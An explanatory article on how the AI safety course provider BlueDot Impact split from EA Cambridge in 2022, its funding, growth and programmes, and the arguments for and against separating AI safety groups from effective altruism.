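# BlueDot Impact's separation from EA Cambridge in 2022, and whether AI safety courses should stand apart from effective altruism groups

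## How a Cambridge reading group became BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses, mainly on AI safety, the technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded it in 2022 to take over courses that had begun at EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in Cambridge, UK.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research project whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others and then act on them. Their causes include global poverty, farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI. EA community groups in cities and universities introduce newcomers to the full range of causes. Field-building means trying to increase the number, skill and organisation of people working on a single problem. EA Cambridge did both, and people in AI safety still disagree about whether the same group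 should.

### The reading group and the pilot

In 2020, the only organised AI safety activity in Cambridge was a regular discussion group. Members read a paper or blog post and then met to discuss it. Nobody had made clear whether members needed to know any machine learning, the method of training programs on data that underlies modern AI. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas to new arrivals. Bernardi, who ran the reading group before he ran the course, remembers that attendance stayed low.

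People who tried to learn alone fared little better. According to Bernardi, the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work on AI safety, or to talk to the researchers. The posts were in no particular order, and beginners couldn't tell which were important and which were half-baked. Conversations took up the researchers' time, and only people confident enough to ask an expert basic questions requested them.

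In November 2020, Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, who offered to put together a curriculum. They tested the first version from January to March 2021 on ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world. Ngo led seven weeks of discussion with five of them, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, took the other five. Erwan wanted the ten participants to facilitate later rounds, so the plan already extended beyond Cambridge, although Bernardi recalls that the original aim was only an onboarding course for the reading group.

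Ngo has said that he based the course on the "fellowships" that effective altruism groups at universities were already running, in which a handful of students read set texts and meet every week with a facilitator. He assembled it almost entirely from existing papers and posts because he had no time to write many new ones. Using existing material turned out to matter. RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course, had tried to write its own, and when its organiser compared the two projects in 2021, they decided that money and senior staff did not explain the difference.

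### The summer 2021 round

Erwan opened applications for a larger round, called AGI Safety Fundamentals, in late May 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He expected about 50 applicants. Erwan has since given the actual number as both 268 and 258, and Bernardi later remembered about 230, all more than four times what Erwan expected. Erwan attributed some of the demand to lockdowns. Bernardi remembers the pandemic pushing a planned Cambridge course online, though the pandemic was already eight months old when Erwan first spoke to Ngo.

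The organisers advertised on AI safety mailing lists and on the EA groups' mailing list and Slack workspace. They accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. To form the groups, they ranked everyone by knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, then divided the ranking into blocks of fifteen participants and three facilitators. An algorithm by Thomas Woodside searched each block's availability for three meeting times, one for each group of five participants. The scheduling website let people in India choose from only one hour of the day, so Erwan had to enter their availability by hand.

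The round began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for people with little background in it. Over the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours a week and joined their group for a weekly 90-minute video call. Groups interested in governance, meaning the laws and institutions that might control AI, replaced the last three weeks' readings with a separate short list. Researchers gave five talks. At the end, participants could spend around ten hours over four weeks on a project of their choice.

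About 120 people, or 71%, came to at least three-quarters of their discussions. Some groups thrived, while a few dwindled until nobody came. The 83 people who filled in the feedback form rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10. They rated the written exercises 5.7, largely because facilitators seldom brought them up. Half the participants did not answer, so the scores are probably too high. Erwan published a long list of his own mistakes, beginning with the lack of a proper team. He had delegated many tasks, but nobody else had ongoing responsibility for things like socials, talks or rescheduling.

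The course still shared a community group's aims as well as its mailing lists. Erwan saw it as a benefit that more people in effective altruism would now understand the risks from AI. He also thought that many participants might do more good working on some other problem, and he wanted the next round to encourage them to think that through instead of deferring to the EA community's beliefs. An organisation that existed only to staff AI safety would have less reason to encourage this.

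### Early objections

Bernardi recalls two complaints about the course from people in the field. Some researchers thought it was unnecessary. They had got in by working through the source material and building their own picture of the problem, and they expected any serious person to do the same. Bernardi agrees that people with that sort of persistence probably did make good researchers, and that in the early days graduates of a course had few places to go next. But he argues that even very able people lose a lot of time designing their own syllabus and may never find the best work, and that a field needs many people at some point. He adds that once somebody has collected the existing ideas in one place, outsiders can see the gaps and criticise what is there.

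The other complaint was that the course might do harm by publicizing AGI. Few people in 2021 thought AGI was within reach, and a popular course on its dangers could prompt talented people to try to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi considered the worry reasonable, but he answers that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. He also says that after ChatGPT came out, AGI was in the news so often that one course could add little publicity.

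The point about ChatGPT doesn't apply to the rounds of 2021 and early 2022, because OpenAI released it in November 2022. The defence of those rounds depends on what applicants wrote about themselves, and Erwan himself suspected that applicants had a reason to overstate their interest in a safety career. Bernardi admits that the answers did not satisfy everyone. Neither complaint was related to the course being based in an EA group.

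### The 2022 course

The next round, from January to March 2022, was about twice the size. BlueDot Impact, which later studied what became of the participants, counts 450 applications and 342 offers for the alignment course, at a cost of roughly £440 a student. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Governance now had a separate track. Erwan and Bernardi ran the alignment course while they worked at EA Cambridge, which the account on BlueDot's website does not mention.

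The first half of Ngo's revised curriculum presented the case for concern, covering what AGI might be, why a system trained on rewards could learn goals its designers never wanted, and how that could end in catastrophe. The second half covered proposed remedies, including training AI on human feedback, splitting a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check, and interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside a neural network. The last week of reading was on governance.

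Two staff members spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one person then spent three months full-time on logistics. The organisers did not know whether people were doing the readings and had only patchy attendance records. EA Cambridge offered facilitators about £800 each, but the organisers still ended up sending last-minute messages to people they knew.

BlueDot calls this round the second iteration of the course. Erwan, advertising it in late 2021, called it the third. The two counts agree if Erwan included the ten-person pilot and BlueDot did not. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* is harder to reconcile with the other records. It lists only reading groups under 2021, and under 2022 the launch of "our first AI safety course with 400 participants". It omits the 168 people of summer 2021, and 400 is more than the 342 offers. The figure may include the governance track, or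 someone may have rounded it up.

### Three founders and a new organisation

Erwan had left his job as executive director of EA Cambridge by 30 November 2022, when he appeared on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). At the time, he was advising the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks.

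Bernardi (2023) describes his engineering background in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine. He spent two years at a Cambridge start-up writing software that recognised sounds such as breaking glass. During the pandemic he began working part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on an algorithm designed to assume the worst case and request human help when an action might cause harm. He applied for a grant to do this full-time, left the start-up and planned on a PhD. Then he met Erwan, who needed someone to run the AI safety course, and running it took the place of his research.

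Saunter had attended the same college as Bernardi, but his subject was alternative proteins, which are substitutes for conventional meat that companies make from plants or cultured animal cells, or by fermentation. Cambridge Global Food Security's *Cambridge Alternative Protein Network* lists him as one of the university network's two co-ordinators. He also wrote a course, and the EIT Food Alt Protein Project's *Welcome to the Fundamentals Program* credits him with the original curriculum, which it adapts for other universities.

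Future of Protein Production's *Cambridge University Alt Protein Society* advertises the original alternative protein course, whose format was much like the AI course's. It was to run for eight weeks from the end of January, with two to three hours of reading a week, a 90-minute facilitated discussion, and a choice of a technical or a policy track. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, helped to develop it. Effective altruism money supported this work too. EA Funds, a grantmaker within the movement, lists $130,000 for EA Cambridge's alternative protein field-building among its animal welfare grants for March and April 2022.

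BlueDot Impact says it was founded in August 2022. Bernardi says that a philanthropic foundation gave it a seed grant, and Open Philanthropy, a funder historically linked to effective altruism, mentions support from June of that year. The founders announced the project in late 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Replying to a comment there, Erwan refers to talks in "August and September of this year", and BlueDot was already linking to the announcement when it invited applications for its next alignment course, due by 5 January 2023.

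In its announcement, BlueDot Impact explained that the team had created a new organisation "so that we could focus solely on the courses". That is a reason to specialise, which is much narrower than a case for leaving effective altruism. The team had just spent months scheduling hundreds of people across time zones, inside a group with other work to do, and could have wanted its own organisation without any quarrel with the movement. BlueDot Impact also openly told applicants that it had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism". In a forum comment from about this period, Erwan urged EA funders to support groups devoted to single causes as well as EA groups, but the founders did not make this argument when they explained the split.

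After the split, BlueDot gave up general community work but kept several of the causes that effective altruists favour, not just AI safety. It took the alternative protein course with it, and by the end of November Hear This Idea was listing a course on biological catastrophes as coming soon. BlueDot described its purpose as getting more people to work on "some of the world's most pressing problems", which is close to how an EA group might put it.

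Commenters on the announcement argued about the name. One asked why the founders had chosen it when another project in biosecurity was already called BlueDot. Erwan replied that they had discussed the overlap with the other BlueDot, had consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity, and would always write "BlueDot Impact" in full. He said the people they surveyed had overwhelmingly preferred the name. A commenter asked whether the other BlueDot had agreed or merely been told, which Erwan's reply had left unclear. Another, who had both organisations in their professional network, was "a little annoyed". BlueDot Impact still tells readers that it is not BlueDot, the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases.

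The legal separation came later. *Filing history for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD*, on the UK's Companies House register, dates the incorporation to 27 June 2023, and *People for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD* shows all three founders becoming directors that day. For the ten months before that, BlueDot had a name, a team and a course to run, but no company under that name, and the announcement had called it a "project". Its former host, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, was itself incorporated only on 30 September 2021, after the summer round had finished its weekly discussions, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC*. On 8 May 2024 it too dropped effective altruism from its name and became Meridian Impact.

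## Funding, staff and reach since 2022

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,009,000 for BlueDot in June 2022, two months before the date BlueDot gives for its founding. This was probably the seed grant that Bernardi mentions. Open Philanthropy chose and recommended grants, while most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

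| Date | Amount first announced | In US dollars | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | $2,009,000 | Good Ventures |
| June 2023 | £300,000 | $388,890 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 | $1,542,364 | Good Ventures |
| August 2024 | £3,867,018 over two years | $4,977,548 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | $25,649,888 | Good Ventures |

All five grants were for general support, so BlueDot didn't have to spend the money on a particular course or project.

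The 2024 grant later shrank by half. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024) lists it at $2,468,511, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's list of grants also had the lower figure. Neither organisation gave a reason there. A loss of confidence seems unlikely, because Open Philanthropy recommended ten times the reduced amount in 2025. The five grants total about $34.6 million as first announced, or about $32.1 million after the cut.

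Open Philanthropy listed the first grant under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", a programme it described as "aimed at growing and empowering the EA community". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a priority today. This grouped BlueDot with projects such as marketing for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In the same month, Open Philanthropy listed about $1 million for SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, under a separate heading for risks from advanced AI. It may not have listed BlueDot there because a grant for general support would also have paid for BlueDot's alternative protein course.

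In 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote about growing the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, which are dangers such as engineered pandemics that could devastate all of humanity. From 2024 it called the area "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It seems to have renamed the whole programme, so the new name is poor evidence that BlueDot itself had moved away from effective altruism.

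### The rest of the $71 million

By November 2026, BlueDot Impact reported having raised $71 million. Open Philanthropy's five grants make up a little under half of that.

Nearly all of the funding beyond Open Philanthropy's grants must be recent. BlueDot Impact put its total funding since 2022 at $34 million in late 2025, and at $35 million in a description written while its headquarters were still in London. Both figures are so close to the sum of Open Philanthropy's grants that other donors could have given very little by then. About $36 million has come in since, roughly as much as in all the earlier years together.

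BlueDot has not said publicly who gave the new money. Its timeline lists $5 million raised in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, which match Open Philanthropy's grants for those years (the first at its original size), but no sum for 2026. The new money could be another grant from Open Philanthropy, under its new name, or it could come from people with no connection to effective altruism. Until BlueDot names the donors, outsiders can't tell whether it still depends on one source.

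The 2025 grant covers three years, and BlueDot gives some of what it raises to other people as grants, so the $71 million is also not a budget for courses.

### Students, staff and offices

BlueDot Impact says it trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These figures add up to 4,800, which is consistent with the total of about 5,000 it gave when it was planning new courses in 2025. It gave a total of more than 7,000 in a later profile, and by November 2026 the total was over 10,000.

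The total number of people BlueDot has trained has doubled since the end of 2024, from 4,800 to 10,000. Over almost two years, that is about 2,700 people a year, fewer than it trained in 2024 alone. At the 2024 pace, the total would be around 11,500. "More than 10,000" could conceivably mean that many, but on the published figures the big jump in enrolment came in 2024, before the big grants and most of the hiring.

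BlueDot also doesn't say whether someone who takes two courses counts once or twice among the people it has "trained". It now encourages students to begin with a general course called AGI Strategy and then take a specialised one.

The permanent staff stayed very small until recently. In late 2025 BlueDot described itself as a five-person team training thousands of people a year. BlueDot Impact's *Work with us*, written soon after the $25 million grant, describes a team of seven and a plan to reach 20. BlueDot had reached 20 by November 2026 and wanted 50 within the next twelve months.

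BlueDot sets salaries by comparison with technology companies in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*, a job advert, offered $150,000 to $225,000 a year plus a 10% pension contribution. Fifty people on that salary would cost between $7.5 million and $11.3 million a year, though most would presumably earn less. The 2025 grant works out at only $8.5 million a year and also has to cover everything else, so a staff of 50 makes sense only with the newer funding.

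The organisation moved from Cambridge to London in 2023. It announced an expansion to San Francisco in 2025 and made the city its headquarters in 2026. Most of the staff now work in London or San Francisco.

### How a small team ran large courses

BlueDot Impact responded to the shortage of facilitators by hiring teaching fellows on short contracts, according to its plan for 2024. Each fellow led five to ten groups and worked between half-time and full-time. Candidates had to lead a mock discussion before BlueDot would hire them, and fellows received further training. They also got far more practice than someone who led a single group in the evenings.

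Software took over much of the administration. It assesses applicants against set criteria, sends welcome emails, collects availability, forms groups and lets participants change groups when their schedules change. BlueDot estimates that the logistics of a course now take about 0.2 of a full-time post, compared with three months of one person's time in 2022. For a three-month course, that would be a drop from about 60 working days to about 12. The estimate presumably excludes building and maintaining the software, for which BlueDot employs an engineer.

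The same software helped with poor attendance. Participants tick off each reading and log in to each session, so staff can see who is taking part. BlueDot disbands any group whose attendance falls too low, so that participants are always with others who turn up.

The 2021 round spread about 25 hours of work over seven weeks, whereas BlueDot Impact now advertises courses of 25 to 40 hours that people can finish in one intensive week or spread over several. Groups have about eight participants instead of five, so the same number of students needs fewer facilitators. Short courses are easier to start every month. BlueDot announced plans for monthly courses in 2024, but its timeline dates their launch to 2025.

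In 2024 BlueDot released its curricula, session plans and exercises for free, along with almost all of its software and
 some video tutorials on setting it up. Several other groups told BlueDot that they were using the tools. But BlueDot put its effort into running courses itself and was not planning much more direct support for local groups.

### From several causes to AI and biosecurity

In its 2022 announcement, BlueDot Impact mentioned alternative proteins alongside AGI safety. Open Philanthropy described BlueDot just as broadly in its grant descriptions for 2023 and 2024, as running online courses to help people "increase the impact of their careers". In 2025 it described BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

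BlueDot no longer lists an alternative protein course. Its four main courses are AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity, and even the biosecurity course is now about defending against biological threats that AI makes possible. BlueDot doesn't mention alternative proteins in its published history, so it gives no date or reason there for dropping the course.

BlueDot also came to believe that "training alone isn't enough". It wanted people to end up working on the problems they had studied, so it began to seek out experienced people. In 2025 it launched its AGI Strategy course alongside a $1 million fund and attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. It invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks" to work in person on ideas for new AI safety companies. The first $130,000 in grants went towards a tool for insurers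 to assess AI risks and towards stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

For a second experiment, BlueDot's staff started with a problem instead of a class, spending three weeks and more than 50 interviews on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. They argued that in a severe pandemic, a lockdown would last only if workers kept delivering food, water and power, and that these workers would stay home if they lacked good masks. By their count, the United States had enough disposable masks to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days and no stockpile for workers in other industries. The staff then looked for an experienced entrepreneur to take on the problem. They estimated that a stockpile of reusable respirators for North America would cost between $1 billion and $20 billion, and that fewer than ten people were working on it full-time.

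The 2021 course left participants to decide what to do next, but BlueDot now describes its strategy as finding "capable owners" for the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity. Only seven of the 20 jobs on its staff list are in the courses team. The others include five in grants and special projects and two "talent investors".

### In-person programmes and grants

BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco for people who have already decided to work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food, and the next round starts in February 2027. Incubator Week lasts five days, and applicants bring a friend or colleague they might start an organisation with. Those who go ahead can receive up to $200,000. BlueDot says it also runs a bootcamp in AI security, and that in 2026 it tried out a four-day "Context Week"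 to help people understand the field and decide how to contribute.

The grants began on a much smaller scale. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants in a few months, averaging around $650. Most recipients were participants or facilitators who needed computing power to test AI models or repeat published safety research. The staff decided that some of their best grants had gone to other things, so they opened the scheme to events and community projects and raised the limit to $10,000. The limit has since risen to $20,000.

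At one point BlueDot planned to increase its grantmaking tenfold from about $400,000. By November 2026 it had awarded $12.6 million, more than three times that target. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* breaks down most of it:

- Rapid grants: $4.3 million in 1,359 grants, or about $3,200 each.
- Career transition grants: $5.3 million in 84 grants, or about $63,000 each, for people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity.
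- Seed grants: $1.5 million in 19 grants for new projects and organisations.
- Media grants: $803,000 in 11 grants for journalists and other creators.

These add up to $11.9 million. The missing $700,000 may have gone to founders through the incubator, or BlueDot may have updated one total before the other.

Grant applicants no longer need to have taken a BlueDot course, but they must live somewhere BlueDot can send money. Its list of excluded countries includes China and India, so someone in India can take the free courses but cannot get a grant to change careers afterwards.

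BlueDot has also begun to share work with its main known funder, Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications for funding from its career programme jointly with BlueDot, but make the final decisions itself.

### What became of the founders

Erwan is still chief executive. Bernardi was co-founder and AI safety lead in autumn 2023, but he soon moved into policy research. He was a 2024 winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he co-wrote a paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI. He then began a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and his biography there lists running the course as past work. He probably left BlueDot around the start of 2024. Neither biography includes an exact date or a reason.

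BlueDot's leadership team consists of Erwan, the chief executive, and one co-founder. The co-founder is most likely Saunter, since Bernardi works elsewhere, but what he does there now is unclear from the title alone.

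## The main views on separating AI safety field-building from effective altruism groups

### Three kinds of separation

A project can separate from effective altruism in at least three ways. It can become legally and managerially independent, with its own company, staff and budget, and stop answering to a community group. It can change its public identity by dropping the movement's name and no longer presenting itself as part of the movement. It can also separate its funding and personal networks by finding donors, staff and students outside the movement.

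BlueDot completed the legal separation in 2023. Its public identity took longer to change, but BlueDot no longer mentions its EA origins and says only that it began as reading groups at the university. Its funding and networks have separated the least from EA because it relied on Open Philanthropy for so long. The EA movement has also sent students to BlueDot. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *The Future of AI Course* advertises a BlueDot course and lists closer engagement with EA among the benefits.

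The founders wanted to focus on the courses, and Erwan called for funding single-cause groups, but neither position is an argument for cutting ties. In Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), BlueDot's first employee discussed how the organisation tries to counter exclusion, elitism and echo chambers. Those were complaints about the AI safety field, and she might have made them even if the courses had started elsewhere. The arguments about separation come mostly from other people.

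### The case for separate AI safety groups

One organiser ran Stanford's EA student group before helping to set up MIT AI Alignment, a student AI safety group. In 2023, after a year of AI safety organising, the organiser argued that anyone who could run either kind of group well would usually do more good by running an AI safety group. The organiser assumed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI was probably the best way to do good, so anyone who disagrees with that has little reason to accept the argument.

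At MIT, the AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as the EA programmes, with similar publicity. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant skills. Around two dozen students with substantial research experience or top results in international competitions took part in the AI programmes, but very few in the EA ones. The organiser reported a similar but slightly smaller gap at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. But ChatGPT came out that year, so the figures can't show how much of the gap was due to the label rather than the news.

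The organiser also thought specialising improved the groups. Someone running an AI safety group has to learn the subject, which puts off people who only like organising and makes it easier for those who do run groups to move into research later. Graduate students and professors were also more willing to come when there was technical work to discuss.

A separate group can also recruit people who do not share effective altruism's moral commitments. The organiser says that many people who work full-time on AI risk are not mainly motivated by impartial concern for future generations. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* similarly argues that most people wouldn't call it altruism to prevent a disaster that would kill them and everyone they know, so a movement with that name loses people who would gladly help to prevent one.

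Commenters replied that applications are only a first step, and that nobody yet knew whether recruits to AI safety would stay for years and give the field much of their time and money, as people who join effective altruism often do. Several knew people who had come through AI safety groups and then applied for jobs making AI more capable, some because they could not find safety jobs. The organiser also had doubts, because many of the most valuable people had joined EA first and moved to AI later, and the new groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups did.

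### Separation for effective altruism's sake

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA), argued for separation because he wanted to protect EA. He made the argument in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a post by a former president of Columbia University's EA group who had just left the movement.

The former president described leading a discussion group of five newcomers. In the last week, one named climate change as the most pressing problem, two named global health and two named AI safety, though neither of those two had any background in AI. The president encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced programmes and did not follow up with the other three. Over several years, such selective attention could fill a group with people who agree about AI, even if nobody asks them to agree. The president admitted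 that this account probably overestimated how much facilitators influence people, since those who stay may have already held similar views.

MacAskill replied that local groups find it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. His "best guess" at a remedy was that AI safety "should have its own movement, separate from EA". Global health and animal welfare already had their own movements, whereas AI safety had largely developed within effective altruism. Separation would let EA groups go back to asking how to do the most good without nearly always giving the same answer. He worried about AI safety "eating EA", because a broad movement would still be needed if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong.

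Another commenter shared the worry but opposed separation. They argued that some people choose AI safety because they have applied EA's principles, and that it would be strange for the movement to send them away for it. They wanted EA to teach its fundamentals better and to take credit for having noticed AI early. Someone else feared that separate conferences and groups would make both sides more narrow-minded, since people working on different causes would no longer meet.

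One commenter raised a simpler argument about honesty. A group that promises to help students find their own cause shouldn't steer them towards AI, but one that calls itself an AI safety group can recruit for AI openly, even if it has the same organisers and donor. Recruiting openly requires a separate public identity but not separate funding.

### Reputation after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The organiser at MIT thought the movement's reputation had deservedly suffered from this and other scandals, just as AI safety was getting favourable attention. Separation also made some spending easier to defend, because large venues and salaries for student organisers look less odd in a technical field than when a charity-minded group pays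 for them.

Students cared less about FTX than the organiser had expected. Most saw it as another story about cryptocurrency. In one survey, only 20% of people who had heard of effective altruism had also heard of FTX.

In 2023, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports many EA groups and conferences, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. Most agreed that EA-branded organisations that wanted to contribute to AI safety should usually drop the brand. Respondents also reported as many unfavourable as favourable views of EA among people outside the movement who did important safety work. The respondents were people CEA's staff already knew, so they were probably friendlier to EA than the field as a whole.

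The damage seems to have lasted longest in recruitment. CEA's chief executive wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that public opinion of EA appeared to have stabilised, but that the brand still made some candidates for communications jobs nervous. One applicant had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV. She changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post mocking people who play down their ties to the movement.

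MacAskill (2025) argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that EA's leaders had worried too much about public relations after FTX. He wrote that this "PR mentality" discouraged good public writing and did little for the brand. He thought EA would be controversial whatever it did, so it might as well say what it believed. This is a good reason for EA organisations to speak plainly, but it gives a separate AI course little reason to take on the controversy.

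BlueDot already existed when FTX collapsed, so the scandal cannot have caused the original split. It may have affected how BlueDot described itself afterwards, but that is a guess.

### The case for effective altruism groups as a route into AI safety

Rob Gledhill, who worked on support for EA groups at CEA, welcomed the new AI safety groups but did not want them to replace EA groups. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) responded to people wondering whether organising EA groups was still worth their time.

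He pointed out that the question of how to do the most good had attracted talented people who would never have come to a talk about AI. Some organisers were also better suited to one kind of group than the other, and if all the best ones chose AI safety, the EA groups might disappear. He wanted people with EA values among those making decisions when advanced AI arrived, because they had thought unusually hard about which catastrophes humanity could recover from. And if the dangers of AI turned out differently from what most effective altruists expected, a network of people interested in how to do the most good would still be useful.

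Gledhill cited a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists as evidence that the groups worked, noting that 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. But the respondents were already involved, and some of them might have become involved without a local group.

Gledhill did not want effective altruists to dominate AI safety. He thought they trusted each other too readily and did not take outsiders' ideas seriously enough, so he hoped they would be a large minority of the field. He also accepted that an EA group gains less by recruiting someone a nearby AI safety group would have reached anyway. One commenter asked why donors who mainly wanted AI safety staff should fund EA groups at all. Gledhill agreed that people with no interest in AI could still do a lot of good.

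In 2025 the director of the web programme at 80,000 Hours, which had by then made AI its focus, argued in a memo that the field needs people who can keep reconsidering what to do, because nobody yet has a reliable plan for making the arrival of AGI go well. In the director's view, the field also needs people who think in moral terms, because AI will raise new moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, and money and power will tempt people to ignore them. The director thought effective altruism encouraged both habits and could not find another movement that did so as well.

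The director thought one alternative, starting a new movement devoted to AGI, would take too long and probably fail. Another was the professional AI safety community, which the director considered good at practical work but not in the habit of asking whether it was the right work. The director conceded that teaching that community to think more like effective altruists would also be reasonable. A course with no connection to an EA group could do this, so the memo's argument is more about what people should learn than about who should employ their teachers.

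Supporters of this view often point to the people who already lead the field. MacAskill quotes Caleb Parikh's list of influential people with at least some connection to EA, including Evan Hubinger, who taught half of the 2021 pilot course. A critic of the memo answered that the people with the most influence over AI are those building it at the leading companies, and that few of them think like effective altruists. The two sides are measuring different things. If "the best AI safety work" means the work that effective altruists value most, it is not surprising that they do most of it.

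Another critic said that EA's work on AI safety had become a talent programme for the AI company Anthropic. In this critic's view, more time in the movement would not make students more flexible, because its members had already decided where to work. Someone with experience of both kinds of work disagreed, saying that effective altruists made up more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects they had worked on, but seemed to be under a quarter of the staff on the big companies' trust and safety teams. Both relied on their own experience, not on a count of where former students went.

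By October 2025 AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses, which MacAskill himself called "probably an error, at least in extent". A typical member is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing, so a new recruit might be too late to help with technical safety if AGI came soon. Students would have more time to prepare for other problems, such as people using AI to seize power or the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings. He thought EA groups were better places to explore such unfamiliar ideas.

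He admitted that few organisations in these newer areas could hire people. He also took seriously the objection that interest in AI safety was booming, and that a university with only an EA group would miss out. He wanted universities to have both kinds of group, with some joint events, and AI safety groups to cover more of the newer problems. He still wanted AI safety to have its own groups, so his view was much closer to his 2023 position than his criticism of the trend suggests.

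### Separate organisations with continuing ties

Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, proposed that the two should grow away from each other. He wanted AI safety to expand among people already working in AI and machine learning, while EA expanded in other causes and as a movement in its own right. EA would then be one small contributor to a much larger AI safety field, as it already was in global health. He stressed that he was very uncertain.

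Michael Plant, commenting on Barnes, compared EA to a university. Students learn what they need and leave, and the university still matters because new students keep arriving. David Nash thought that AI safety had probably missed chances to grow because it lacked a clearer identity of its own. He had met someone at an EA conference in 2023 who had completed an AI safety fellowship but didn't know the conference would cover AI until somebody suggested going.

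Other commenters worried that people would leave if AI safety and effective altruism did not separate. One pointed out that effective altruists had spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion in international health aid from all sources. People interested in global health therefore had plenty of other places to go, and some already felt out of place at EA conferences. Another commenter feared that people who couldn't find work elsewhere would switch to AI for the funding. Geoffrey Miller instead wanted more overlap, because AI safety researchers had written very little about how advanced AI might affect animals and he thought EA's animal welfare advocates could help.

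In *Four Goals for EA Community Building* (2025), an organiser working with students at EA Cambridge, where BlueDot's courses began, described what such groups might still do. The organiser thought that AI safety had "somewhat spun out of EA" and that general discussions of principles could seem boring by comparison. But an EA group could still help students choose a cause, bring together people from different causes, and encourage those who had chosen AI to work on its most serious risks. It could also be the first place where new and strange ideas were discussed. The organiser admitted that it was hard to bring causes together because few students knew two of them well.

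CEA has made a similar choice about its identity. In 2024 its new chief executive wrote that "EA is not AI safety", and CEA repeated this in 2025. CEA promotes a set of principles and lets people choose a cause, but it also helped build separate infrastructure for AI safety. Kairos, which now provides most of the support for university AI safety groups, was a CEA spin-out, according to a 2026 forum post previewed beside *ChristianKleineidam's Quick takes*.

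The experts surveyed by Justen and colleagues also leaned towards this arrangement. Most wanted separate EA and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities, but they were unsure about the top 100, where there may be fewer students and organisers to split between two groups. Most thought that contact with EA generally improved people's AI safety work by teaching them to set priorities and take risks seriously. The main drawbacks they mentioned were EA's reputation for being cultish and its tendency to direct promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work.

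BlueDot's courses, for example, teach some effective altruist ideas without the EA label. MacAskill was pleased that its AGI Strategy course included readings on coups carried out with AI, one of the neglected problems he wanted EA groups to discuss, but he wanted BlueDot to go further.

Supporters of this view say little about one drawback of continuing ties. A course with its own name but the same donors and advisers could steer students just as the Columbia group did, and students would find it harder to see where the advice came from. The course could avoid this by being open about its history and funding, even if it no longer used the effective altruism name.

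### The factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, particularly how much effective altruism matters apart from its work on AI. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- Does an AI safety label attract capable people whom an EA label would put off, or mostly people who would have come anyway?
- Do people who join without EA's moral commitments stay in safety work as long, and how many go on to make AI more capable?
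- Does learning about effective altruism improve people's judgement about AI safety, or do people with good judgement tend to join EA?
- How much do FTX and other scandals still deter the students and professionals whom the courses want to reach?
- When an AI safety group opens nearby, does the EA group become more open about causes, or does it lose its members and organisers?
- How much independence does a separate organisation gain if its donors and staff still come from the same network?

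## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

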